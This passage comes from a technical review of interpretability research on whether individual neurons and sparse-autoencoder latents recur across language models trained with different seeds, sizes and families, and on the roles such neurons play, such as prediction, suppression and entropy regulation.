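| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles the share, and raising it by 0.1 cuts the share by more than half. Training time has a much smaller effect over this range. The share hardly changes between the second checkpoint and the third, which is three quarters of the way through training.

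At the original threshold, the repeat gives 5.71%, more than a third higher than the first study's 4.16%, even though both used the same five models and nearly the same rule. Part of the gap probably comes from a change in the scoring. Nandan and colleagues scored model a against each of the other four separately and averaged the four percentages, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's four scores before applying the threshold. Averaging first evens out the scores, so fewer end up far above the typical value. The smaller text sample and the earlier checkpoint may also contribute. Both studies used only model a as the reference, so a count with b or c as the reference would give some idea of the margin of error.

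Best-match pairing inflates the count because several neurons in one model can match the same neuron in another. If model a has five neurons for the word "an" and model b has one, all five can match that one, and all five count as universal. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many apparent duplicates they found, including 105 neurons that respond to the beginning of a sequence. The 1,253 universal neurons must therefore do fewer than 1,253 distinct things, perhaps far fewer.

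It is unclear why a model would keep duplicates. One reason may be weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights. A neuron whose input weights have length p and whose output weights have length q adds p² + q² to this sum. Two neurons with the same input weights, each with output weights half as large, have the same combined effect but add 2p² + q²/2, which is smaller whenever q is more than about 1.4 times p. Other possible causes are dropout (random deletions during training, although these models applied it to the MLP's output and not to single neurons) and leftovers from an earlier stage of training. The duplicates might also form an ensemble, with partly independent errors that average out. Or they might match only on common features, while each also responds to rarer features of its own.

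Gurnee and colleagues compared weights and found very few literal copies, which they take as support for the last two explanations. If the last one is right, a universal neuron may be only partly universal. With the invented baseline of 0.245, a neuron passes at an average raw correlation of 0.745, and a correlation of that size leaves more than 40% of the variance in one neuron's activation unexplained by the other. Rare features could easily be part of that unexplained variance.

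### Few shared neurons, many shared features

A share of 1–5% would be strong evidence against universality if each neuron represented one feature, but not if many neurons represent several features each (are polysemantic).

A neuron that responds to cats and cars might most closely match one in another model that responds to cats and dogs. If the features are independent and contribute equally to the activations, the correlation is 0.5 and the excess over the baseline is lower, so the neuron is not universal. In general, two neurons that each mix k such features and share s of them have a correlation of s/k. With a baseline of 0.245, two neurons with four features each would need to share at least three to count as universal.

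Large overlaps of this kind are improbable if models combine features at random. In the published version of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues use this point to explain why universal neurons should tend to be monosemantic, because the more unrelated features a neuron responds to, the less likely another model is to contain a neuron with the same set. In a made-up example, suppose two models each have 98,304 neurons and represent the same 10,000 features, and each neuron responds to two features picked at random. Every feature would then appear in about 20 neurons of each model. But there are about 50 million possible pairs, so the second model would have only about a 0.2% chance of containing any particular pair, and almost none of the first model's neurons would recur in it.

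Nobody thinks that real models combine features purely at random, but the example shows that every feature can recur even when few neurons do. Earlier findings make this a practical concern. Gurnee and colleagues cite older work, mostly on image models, in which Yixuan Li and colleagues (2015) found that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) likewise found that networks do not converge on a unique basis, so two layers can represent the same things while distributing them differently over their neurons.

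Gurnee and colleagues seem to have become more careful about what the low share implies. In the preprint, they called it further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. The published conclusion omits this remark and replaces "are universal" with "pass a certain threshold of universality". The milder wording fits the experiment better, because the count shows that most neurons in one model have no close counterpart in another but doesn't show how many features do.

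### Whether the share falls as models grow

GPT-2-small has about a third as many neurons as GPT-2-medium, but its share of universal neurons is more than three times as large, so it also has more of them in total. Gurnee and colleagues raise the possibility that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, but leave the question open because they had no larger models with several seeds.

The paper's data give good reason to doubt that size explains the difference between GPT-2-small and GPT-2-medium. Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2-small, yet its share is close to that of GPT-2-medium. Pythia-160M and GPT-2-small differ in training text, position encoding and use of dropout, so something other than size can evidently change the share by a factor of three. GPT-2-small also has more pairs of neurons with similar weights, and counting near-duplicates separately will raise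 its share.

Indirect evidence from the same period was mixed on whether the share rises or falls with model size. Bills et al. (2023), at OpenAI, found that larger models have fewer neurons with good verbal explanations, which suggests a falling share. Gurnee et al. (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for over 100 features in models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that representations become sparser with size on average, with features concentrated in fewer neurons. Larger models might therefore have more dedicated neurons, and so more matches.

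Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They use a different rule, under which two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the whole of the other model, with no minimum correlation. They call these neurons Rosetta Neurons. In one experiment, they compared two Pythia seeds at each of five sizes, using the same training text, recipe and number of training tokens throughout. The table shows their shares alongside those of Gurnee and colleagues.

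| Model | Neurons | Excess correlation above 0.5 | Mutual best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 8.6% |
| GPT-2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | | 5.3% |
| GPT-2-medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | |

The number of matches rises from 517 in the smallest models to 5,178 in the largest, but the number of neurons rises faster, so the share that matches falls. Dravid and colleagues fitted a power law in which the number of matches grows as the number of neurons to the power 0.68. Under this fit, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the matches by about 1.6 and the share by about 0.8.

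Chance matches don't explain the fall. Before any training, the same procedure found 51 matches in the 14M models and 106 in the 410M models. Subtracting them leaves shares of 15.2% and 5.2%. In separate comparisons between model families, Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's token positions before computing the correlations, and the number of matches dropped to between 20 and 100, with no clear trend. They also relaxed the rule so that each neuron only had to be among the other's top few matches. This produced more matches, but their number still grew more slowly than the number of neurons, which makes it less likely that the trend is caused by near-duplicate neurons sharing a best match.

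The trend depends on the stage of training. After 1,000 steps, the 410M models had 9,770 matches, nearly twice as many as at the end, and the number of matches rose slightly faster with model size than the number of neurons did across the five sizes. The pattern stabilized after about 25,000 steps, or some 50 billion tokens. Comparing a well-trained small model with a barely trained large one could therefore be misleading about the effect of size.

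For Pythia-160M the two rules differ by a factor of nearly seven. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) call one criterion stronger than another if everything that passes the first also passes the second. They argue that studies of the same models can reach conflicting conclusions because their criteria differ in strength. Their argument is about comparing whole representations, but the definition also applies to neurons, and neither rule here is stronger than the other. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.3 can be each other's best match and still fail the excess test. A neuron with a near-duplicate in its own model can pass the excess test and fail the mutual one, because its counterpart correlates more strongly with the duplicate. The two columns therefore measure different quantities, though both percentages fall with size within a family.

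Dravid and colleagues explain the fall with a model of how a network might divide its neurons among features. Rank the features by importance, and let the importance of feature r be proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Let sᵣ be the isolation of feature r: the variance that it contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. Isolating a feature brings a benefit of log(1 + sᵣ) times its importance, so each further improvement is worth less than the one before. The total isolation available is proportional to the number of neurons, N. The best allocation is then

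sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to rank r₀, and 0 beyond it

The total isolation used grows roughly as r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N. A larger network isolates more features, but it also uses part of its extra capacity to make the important ones cleaner. Two neurons dominated by the same feature, with isolation s in both models, correlate at s/(1 + s). Any fixed correlation cut-off therefore corresponds to an isolation cut-off, and the number of features above it also grows as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.68 corresponds to a β of about 1.5.

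This explanation is plausible but not yet well tested, because Dravid and colleagues did not measure β independently of the counts it is meant to explain. They also assume that the two networks have the same features in nearly the same order of importance, so their model can't show that features recur. It does show that the share of matching neurons can shrink steadily as networks get larger, even when both networks have every important feature in common.

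The trend continues in much larger models, at least when the models compared come from different families. Dravid and colleagues paired models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, up to about 30 billion parameters. Because the tokenizers differed, they cut the text only where both tokenizers had a boundary and averaged each neuron's activations within the resulting pieces. The number of matches again followed power laws, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a fifty-fold increase in neurons reduces the share that match to between a seventh and a third of its starting value. In a parallel experiment on image models, however, one family, DINOv3, showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the reason is the extra constraints its developers placed on its internal representations during training.

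The original question, about excess correlation, remains open. Dravid and colleagues compared one pair of seeds at each size, which gives no margin of error, and they did not apply a threshold. The PolyPythias models, with ten runs at each of five sizes, would suit a count that uses a threshold and reports a margin of error.

Changing only the seed is assumed to give an upper bound on how many neurons recur after larger changes. The bound holds narrowly in Dravid and colleagues' results. They found 3,156 mutual matches between two seeds of Pythia-160M, and 2,672, about 15% fewer, between Pythia-160M and the GPT-2 model of similar size, which has a different developer, tokenizer and training text. The share of matching neurons falls with model size between families as well as between seeds, so two large models from different families probably don't share a larger fraction of their neurons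 than two small models that differ only in seed, even if the number of matching neurons is far higher.

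## Which neurons recur and what they do

The 1–5% of neurons that pass the excess-correlation test have unusual weights and activations, which can be measured without knowing what the neurons respond to. Gurnee and colleagues compared these universal neurons in GPT-2-small, GPT-2-medium and Pythia-160M with the other neurons in the same layers. Universal neurons tend to have long weight vectors. Their input biases are strongly negative, so the sum w · x + b that enters the activation function is usually well below zero and the neuron's output is close to zero. The sum is occasionally very large, whereas in other neurons it roughly follows a bell curve.

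Both traits fit the idea that these neurons matter and that each detects something specific. Weight decay penalises long weight vectors, so these vectors are likely to stay long during training only if they improve predictions enough to offset the penalty. A neuron that detects one uncommon thing should be inactive most of the time.

The correlation test may favour such neurons, though, so the profile may partly reflect what correlation easily detects. If a neuron is nearly silent except on one token in a thousand, those few tokens account for nearly all of its variance, and another neuron with similar activations on them will correlate strongly with it even if their small activations elsewhere differ. A neuron that is active across all tokens will correlate strongly only with one that has similar activations on almost all of them.

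### Six families

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues first inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label y, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun". Some labels come from the spelling of the token and others from spaCy, a program that tags grammar. The score for a neuron with activation v is

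score = 1 − [(1 − β) Var(v | y = 0) + β Var(v | y = 1)] / Var(v)

where β is the share of tokens with the label. The fraction is the variance that remains within the two groups of tokens, so the score is the share of the neuron's variance that the label explains. Suppose that 1% of tokens are commas, and that a neuron's activation averages 3 on commas (with a variance of 1) and 0 on everything else (with a variance of 0.01). The variance within the groups is then about 0.02 and the total is about 0.11, which gives a score of 0.82.

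The tests and the manual inspection turned up these families:

| Family | Example | Where in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Activates on the word "an" | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | Activates on a single letter, and less strongly on tokens that start with it | A subclass of unigram neurons |
| Previous-token | Activates if the token before contained a comma | Most often layers 4–6, counting from 0 |
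| Position | Activation depends on how far into the text the token is | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Activates on negation | No particular depth |
| Semantic | Activates on places in Canada | Not reported |

Unigram neurons are the most common. Eighteen of the 26 English letters have at least one universal alphabet neuron, and some have several. Gurnee and colleagues found most of the previous-token neurons by accident. After noticing one that tracked commas, they reran the unigram tests with every label shifted by one token and found many more. For position neurons, they measured the mutual information between activation and position, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

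Unigram neurons are a little odd, because the model already has a learned vector for each token and could store facts about the word "an" there. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these vectors are too small to hold everything about a token, so the first layers extend them. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) support this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They removed single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that most middle layers were dispensable, but removing the first layer was catastrophic. They concluded that the first layer works more like part of the token's initial vector than like an ordinary layer.

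Unigram neurons also help explain the near-duplicates that inflate the count of universal neurons. A common word can have four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it. The same letters can also stand alone, begin a longer word or fall in the middle of one ("an", "anagram", "Gigantism"). Some apparent duplicates respond differently to these variants, so neurons that look identical under the label "an" can have slightly different functions. This fits the earlier finding that very few of them have nearly identical weights.

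### What the tests can miss

Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons only into families for which they could write a test. A program can easily check whether a token starts with "q", but checking whether a passage is sarcastic is much harder. For semantic neurons, they had only the source of each document, such as a medical abstract, and topics they had labelled by hand. They acknowledge that this leaves many interpretable neurons uncategorised. Unigram neurons could therefore appear abundant partly because token properties are easier to label. The paper doesn't report what overall share of universal neurons the tests explain.

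Dravid and colleagues studied the Rosetta Neurons they found by comparing Pythia with OPT, a model family from Meta. Instead of using hand-written tests, they took the 20 passages that activated each neuron most and looked up what kind of document each passage came from. In larger Pythia models, more of these passages came from code and mathematics, and fewer came from general prose and conversation. Randomly chosen non-matching neurons showed no such trend. All the Pythia models trained on the same mix of text, so the trend did not arise because larger models had seen more code. A catalogue based on GPT-2, which includes neurons that respond to letters and commas, probably understates how specialised the recurring neurons of a larger model are.

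One of these neurons, in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, responds to JavaScript code. Dravid and colleagues used its average activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and completeness. Another neuron in the same layer also seemed to respond to JavaScript but had no match in OPT. It picked out a good deal of PHP as well and scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random selection. This comparison illustrates the difference between the two groups, but it includes only one neuron from each, so it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

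### Roles read from the weights

All of this concerns what makes a neuron activate. What a neuron does once it is active can be read from its output weights. At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score per token of the vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If gₜ is the matrix's row for token t, a neuron with activation a and output weights u changes that token's logit directly by roughly

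a (u · gₜ)

Computing u · gₜ for all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary gives a profile of the words that the neuron promotes and suppresses. Gurnee and colleagues found three recurring shapes:

- Prediction neurons raise a small, coherent set of tokens and leave the rest nearly alone. One raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. The profile has high kurtosis (a few extreme values) and positive skew (the extremes are on the positive side).
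- Suppression neurons lower such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. The kurtosis is high and the skew negative.
- Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that do not. The profile has a high variance.

Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers have one of these shapes. Gurnee and colleagues also computed the same statistics for every neuron, universal or not, in all five GPT-2-medium seeds. Prediction neurons become common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them at the very end. This pattern is nearly identical across the five seeds. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters gave largely the same result, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise just because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score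 them at the end.

Lad and colleagues extended the comparison to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons again appeared around the midpoint, peaked about 85% of the way through and then gave way to suppression neurons. The number of these neurons varied much more between models than their order did. Prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of some layers in the Phi models, 5 to 8 times the density in GPT-2. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same classification to newer models, including looped ones, which run one block of layers several times. Most of the looped models have their prediction and suppression neurons in the final layers, which run only once.

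Some roles depend on the input weights too. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the direction a neuron detects with the direction it writes. Many neurons in the early-middle layers write something similar to what they detect, possibly adding related concepts, while neurons that remove what they detect play a larger role in later layers. The paper hypothesizes that these types are linked to stages of processing, but leaves testing this with ablation experiments to later work.

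### A role can recur without a matching neuron

Two models can both have prediction neurons without having any universal neurons. For example, one model might have a neuron that raises the probability of years and a neuron that raises the probability of pronouns, while a second model has one neuron for years and months together and one for single digits. All four are prediction neurons, and they may sit at the same depth, but possibly none has a counterpart in the other model with an excess correlation above 0.5, so none would count as universal.

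The depth pattern can be almost the same in every seed of GPT-2-medium, even though only about 1% of the neurons are universal, because it is a much weaker kind of recurrence. Models can have the same types of neuron at the same depths even if the individual neurons handle different words.

If several neurons share a task, two models can divide it differently among them and still predict equally well, which would make mismatches between individual neurons more likely. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons for years are most active when the next token actually is a year. They propose that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons, each with its own errors, combine into a better estimate. Lad and colleagues tested a version of this idea on the ending "-ing". They trained simple classifiers to tell whether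 "ing" came next from the activations of 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons. Classifiers that used several neurons were more accurate than those that used any single one, and some were more accurate than the model's own top prediction.

### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons are stranger because they have almost no direct effect on any particular word. Gurnee and colleagues found the first by listing the neurons with the longest weight vectors in a GPT-2-medium model. Most of these only marked the beginning of a sequence. The neuron with the fifteenth-longest vector was in the last layer, where neurons can affect only the prediction, yet it had the flattest logit profile in the model. Training had kept its weights large even though it seemed to do nothing.

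The explanation is in the final layer norm, a step between the last layer and the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries and divides them by their standard deviation. An entropy neuron works through that division:

1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the unembedding barely reads.
2. The stream is now longer, so the layer norm divides it by a larger number.
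3. Everything else in the stream shrinks by the same factor, and so do the differences between the logits.
4. Softmax turns the compressed logits into flatter probabilities. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but their entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, goes up.

If the centred stream has length R and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length h, the logits shrink by a factor of √(1 + h²/R²). For example, three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If h is 1.73 times R, the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0 and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model makes the same prediction with less confidence.

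Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron's activation to various values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the layer norm's divisor and the entropy, but mostly did not change the rank of the correct token. A neuron one layer earlier, which writes in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.89), had the reverse effect. They found a similar pair in GPT-2-small. But setting a neuron's activation does not establish how the model uses it on ordinary text, and they also saw cases where a higher activation lowered the entropy.

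Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, filled much of this gap. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error), first normally and then with the layer norm's divisor frozen at its original value. In GPT-2-small, freezing the divisor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it in some cases, but made no real difference for random neurons. They also found that the direction that the unembedding barely reads is a group of about a dozen directions, out of 768. Changes along these directions have almost no effect on any logit, and the six neurons write almost exclusively to them.

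Entropy neurons with the same combination of traits also appear in other families, including Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. These models differ from GPT-2 in developer, training text and size, so the neurons recur across much larger changes than a new seed. For the clearest entropy neurons, the layer norm accounts for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2-small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout may be one reason for the difference, since a Pythia-160M trained with dropout had a more pronounced group of unread directions than one trained without it.

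On real text, entropy neurons seem to hedge the model's predictions. In GPT-2-small, the strongest one makes correct predictions slightly worse and confident errors less severe. When a passage repeats, the model becomes very sure of each next word. Holding this neuron at its average value from before the repeat cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally limits that confidence.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests the mechanism by removing the top three entropy neurons from GPT-2-medium. In the original model, this lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In versions retrained to work without layer norm, removing the same neurons had almost no effect on the loss.

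The way researchers identify these neurons can make them seem more universal than the evidence supports. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) takes the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output weights and selects the ten with the flattest logit profiles. This rule returns ten neurons for any model, even one without the mechanism. The paper finds largely the same ten before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, but the two versions share most of their training and are not independent. The frozen-divisor test is better evidence because a model without the mechanism would fail it, but Stolfo and colleagues looked for the role in each model separately and did not match neurons between models.

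### Attention-deactivation neurons

The last role concerns attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention component. A head distributes a total attention of 1 over the tokens so far and adds up what it copies from each. Heads often put nearly all their attention on the marker that opens the sequence. In a GPT-2-medium model, the median head copies a signal from this marker that is about 19 times smaller than the one it copies from other tokens. A head that gives the marker 95% of its attention is therefore in effect switched off, because it copies little from the marker and has only 5% of its attention left for everything else.

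Some neurons seem to control this switch. Gurnee and colleagues scored each pair of neuron and head by how much the neuron's output weights would push the head's attention towards the marker. When they removed the contribution of one high-scoring neuron in layer 4 from the input to a head in layer 5, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. Other neurons switch a head on instead.

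The evidence for universality is weakest for this role. The paper gives six examples, all from GPT-2-medium, and reports no comparison across seeds.

### When universal neurons appear, and whether they matter

In the GPT-2-small models that Nandan and colleagues followed through training, the share of universal neurons rose only from about 5% at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through, to about 6% at the last. Most of the growth therefore happened before the first checkpoint. Dravid and colleagues looked earlier, in two seeds of Pythia-160M, and found 97 mutual matches before training, 5,192 after 1,000 steps, 2,905 after 10,000 and about 3,200 from 25,000 onwards. Their matching rule is different, but these counts suggest that recurring neurons form very early and that many of the first ones do not last.

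Universal neurons are stable later in training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one of Nandan and colleagues' checkpoints were still universal at the next, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. The shares of universal neurons at the two checkpoints correspond to roughly 1,750 and 2,050 neurons, so if 80% of the first group stayed universal, almost a third of the second group would be new. Some of this turnover must come from neurons that cross the 0.5 threshold without changing much.

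Nandan and colleagues also tested how much universal neurons affect the model's predictions by setting them to zero. Removing all of them, about 5% of the model's neurons, changed the predictions substantially and clearly increased the loss. Removing those in the first layer did far more damage than removing those in any other layer, which is expected if the first layer completes the token's initial vector.

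The weak point of this experiment is its control, in which Nandan and colleagues removed all the non-universal neurons. They report that this barely changed the predictions, which would mean that the model hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons. This is hard to believe, and the experiment may have removed fewer neurons than the description implies. They do not report any comparison with non-universal neurons that were as active as the universal ones or had equally large weights.

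Dravid and colleagues used a better control. They removed the 2,672 neurons of Pythia-160M that had a match in GPT-2. For comparison, they removed the same number of unmatched neurons, with the same distribution over layers, and repeated this five times. Removing the matched neurons harmed the model's predictions much more. The number of neurons removed and their depth can't explain this difference, but the size of their weights or their activity might. Universal neurons have longer weight vectors than their neighbours, so deleting one may remove more from the residual stream. To test whether recurrence matters apart from this effect, an experiment would need to pair each recurring neuron with a non-recurring one from the same layer whose average contribution to the stream is equally large.

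## How many latents recur when only the autoencoder's seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the model's own training text. Under their strict matching rule, which uses both encoder and decoder directions, 42% of the latents matched. Most of the rest, the "orphans", did not come close to matching. The average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder directions gave the same partner and 0.33 for those whose directions gave different partners.

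The share was lower still in Llama 3 8B, which is about 50 times larger than Pythia-160M. Two SAEs trained on one of its MLPs, with roughly 131,000 latents each, shared 30% of them. That is about 39,000 latents, compared with 14,000 in Pythia-160M, so the larger model had more matches despite the lower share. Neurons followed the same pattern in larger models.

Two runs can't show whether an orphan is a one-off or a latent that the second run happened not to learn. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new SAE, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would be unmatched in all eight. Latents must therefore differ a great deal in how reproducible they are. The share of unmatched latents also fell more and more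 slowly as seeds were added. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that falls to zero, but that is a long extrapolation from at most nine SAEs.

### The chance that a latent reappears

With enough seeds, each latent can have its own recurrence rate. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and 64 of them active per token. Every SAE processed the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One SAE serves as the anchor, and the other N = 95 are searched for each of its latents:

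Xᵢ = the number of other SAEs with a latent whose decoder similarity to latent i is at least 0.7

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

A latent that appears in 57 of the 95 has an estimated reappearance probability of 0.60. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is at most about 0.05 here. With nine SAEs it could be as large as 0.18, which is too large to distinguish a latent that recurs half the time from one that recurs three quarters of the time.

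The average p̂ was about 0.75. About 52% of the latents were stable, which here means they reappeared in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in four or fewer. For the average to be 0.75, the remaining 38% must reappear in about 60% of the SAEs on average.

The earlier 42% is comparable to the average p̂ over all latents, not to the 52%. That average gives the share of latents that a typical second SAE would match, which is what a comparison of two runs measures. The stable share is a much stricter measure, since it excludes a latent that recurs in 90% of runs.

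Small differences in these shares mean little. The same paper also reports 45% stable and 8% unstable latents for what appears to be the same configuration. The two sets of results may differ because this one uses fewer SAEs.

### Orphans that make sense

Some of the latents that fail to recur are easy to interpret, so not all of them are noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain every latent in two of their SAEs. They scored each explanation by how well a judge model could use it to tell 100 passages that activated the latent from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. Latents that recurred in more of the nine SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored well.

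One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair because the first explanation scored high and the second low, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. But it does show that someone who trains one SAE and catalogues its latents will miss some interpretable ones.

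Gerasimov and colleagues give a better idea of which latents are typically missed. They too generated explanations, and kept those that scored above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. After reading 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 new ones into the two groups.

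Unstable latents also fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and contributed less to the reconstruction. In this model, then, a second seed mostly changes which word fragments get their own latent. Any missing latent leaves a researcher's inventory incomplete, but missing a fragment such as "Tor" matters less than missing a concept.

### SAE type and sparsity

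The type of SAE affects recurrence more than almost any other choice researchers make. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their count for five types, with the same model, layer and number of latents (16,384). Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. HierarchicalTopK is a version of TopK that trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

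| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
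| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are by far the most reproducible, but they reconstruct less accurately. With about the same number of active latents, the ReLU SAE leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for the TopK SAE. Even a TopK SAE with half as many active latents reconstructs better than the ReLU SAE. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, including at matched sparsity.

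However, SAEs that reconstruct equally well can differ in reproducibility. At an explained variance of 90.2%, 11.8% of a TopK SAE's latents are unstable, compared with 3.8% of a JumpReLU SAE's. The JumpReLU SAE is less sparse, though, with 93 active latents to the TopK SAE's 80.

In TopK autoencoders, raising k improves reconstruction but lowers recurrence. Going from 32 to 80 active latents more than doubles the share of unstable latents. Paulo and Belrose found an effect in the same direction on Pythia-160M.

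Song and colleagues found nearly the opposite order. The 2025 preprint of their paper on consistency reports PW-MCC, their average similarity score, for seven types of SAE. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored highest (0.82) and ReLU lowest (0.47). On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, TopK was again highest (0.79) and ReLU lowest (0.57). JumpReLU scored close to ReLU on Pythia-160M (0.49) but was second to TopK on Gemma (0.74).

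Dead latents, which have stopped activating, probably account for much of the conflict. A dead latent gets little or no training signal, so its direction depends on its initialization, and an SAE trained with another seed wouldn't be expected to contain the same one. Song and colleagues found that their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M had more latents that rarely or never activated, and that these lowered the ReLU average. For example, if half of a dictionary is dead and matches at 0.10, the average is only 0.48 even when the live latents match at 0.85.

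The ReLU SAEs in the table above must have had very few dead latents, because a dead latent would normally count as unstable and only 0.3% of their latents did. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra training loss that pushes inactive latents back into use. So it may well be that the live latents of a ReLU SAE are very reproducible while its dictionary as a whole is not. Scoring only the live latents of both sets of SAEs would test this.

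Tuning also differed, because Song and colleagues tuned each type for consistency. On Pythia-160M, the sparsest setting they tried was best for both TopK and ReLU, which fits the effect of k in the table. An even stronger sparsity penalty might have improved ReLU's consistency further. On Gemma, the best k was 80, although they also tried 20 and 40, so fewer active latents are not always better.

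How many latents recur also depends on the training objective. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small in three ways. The first kind, the standard one, was trained to reconstruct the activations at its own layer. The second was trained to preserve the model's final predictions but not its activations, and the third to preserve both the predictions and the activations at later layers. Two seeds learned similar latents with the first and third objectives but quite different ones with the second, so ReLU with an L1 penalty is not enough to make an SAE reproducible. Apparently, many sets of latents can lead to the same predictions, and reconstructing activations somewhere in the model narrows the choice.

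### Width and layer

On the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less. They concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they scale up. The wider comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, with TopK SAEs on three models, is less clear-cut:

| Model | Layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
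| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
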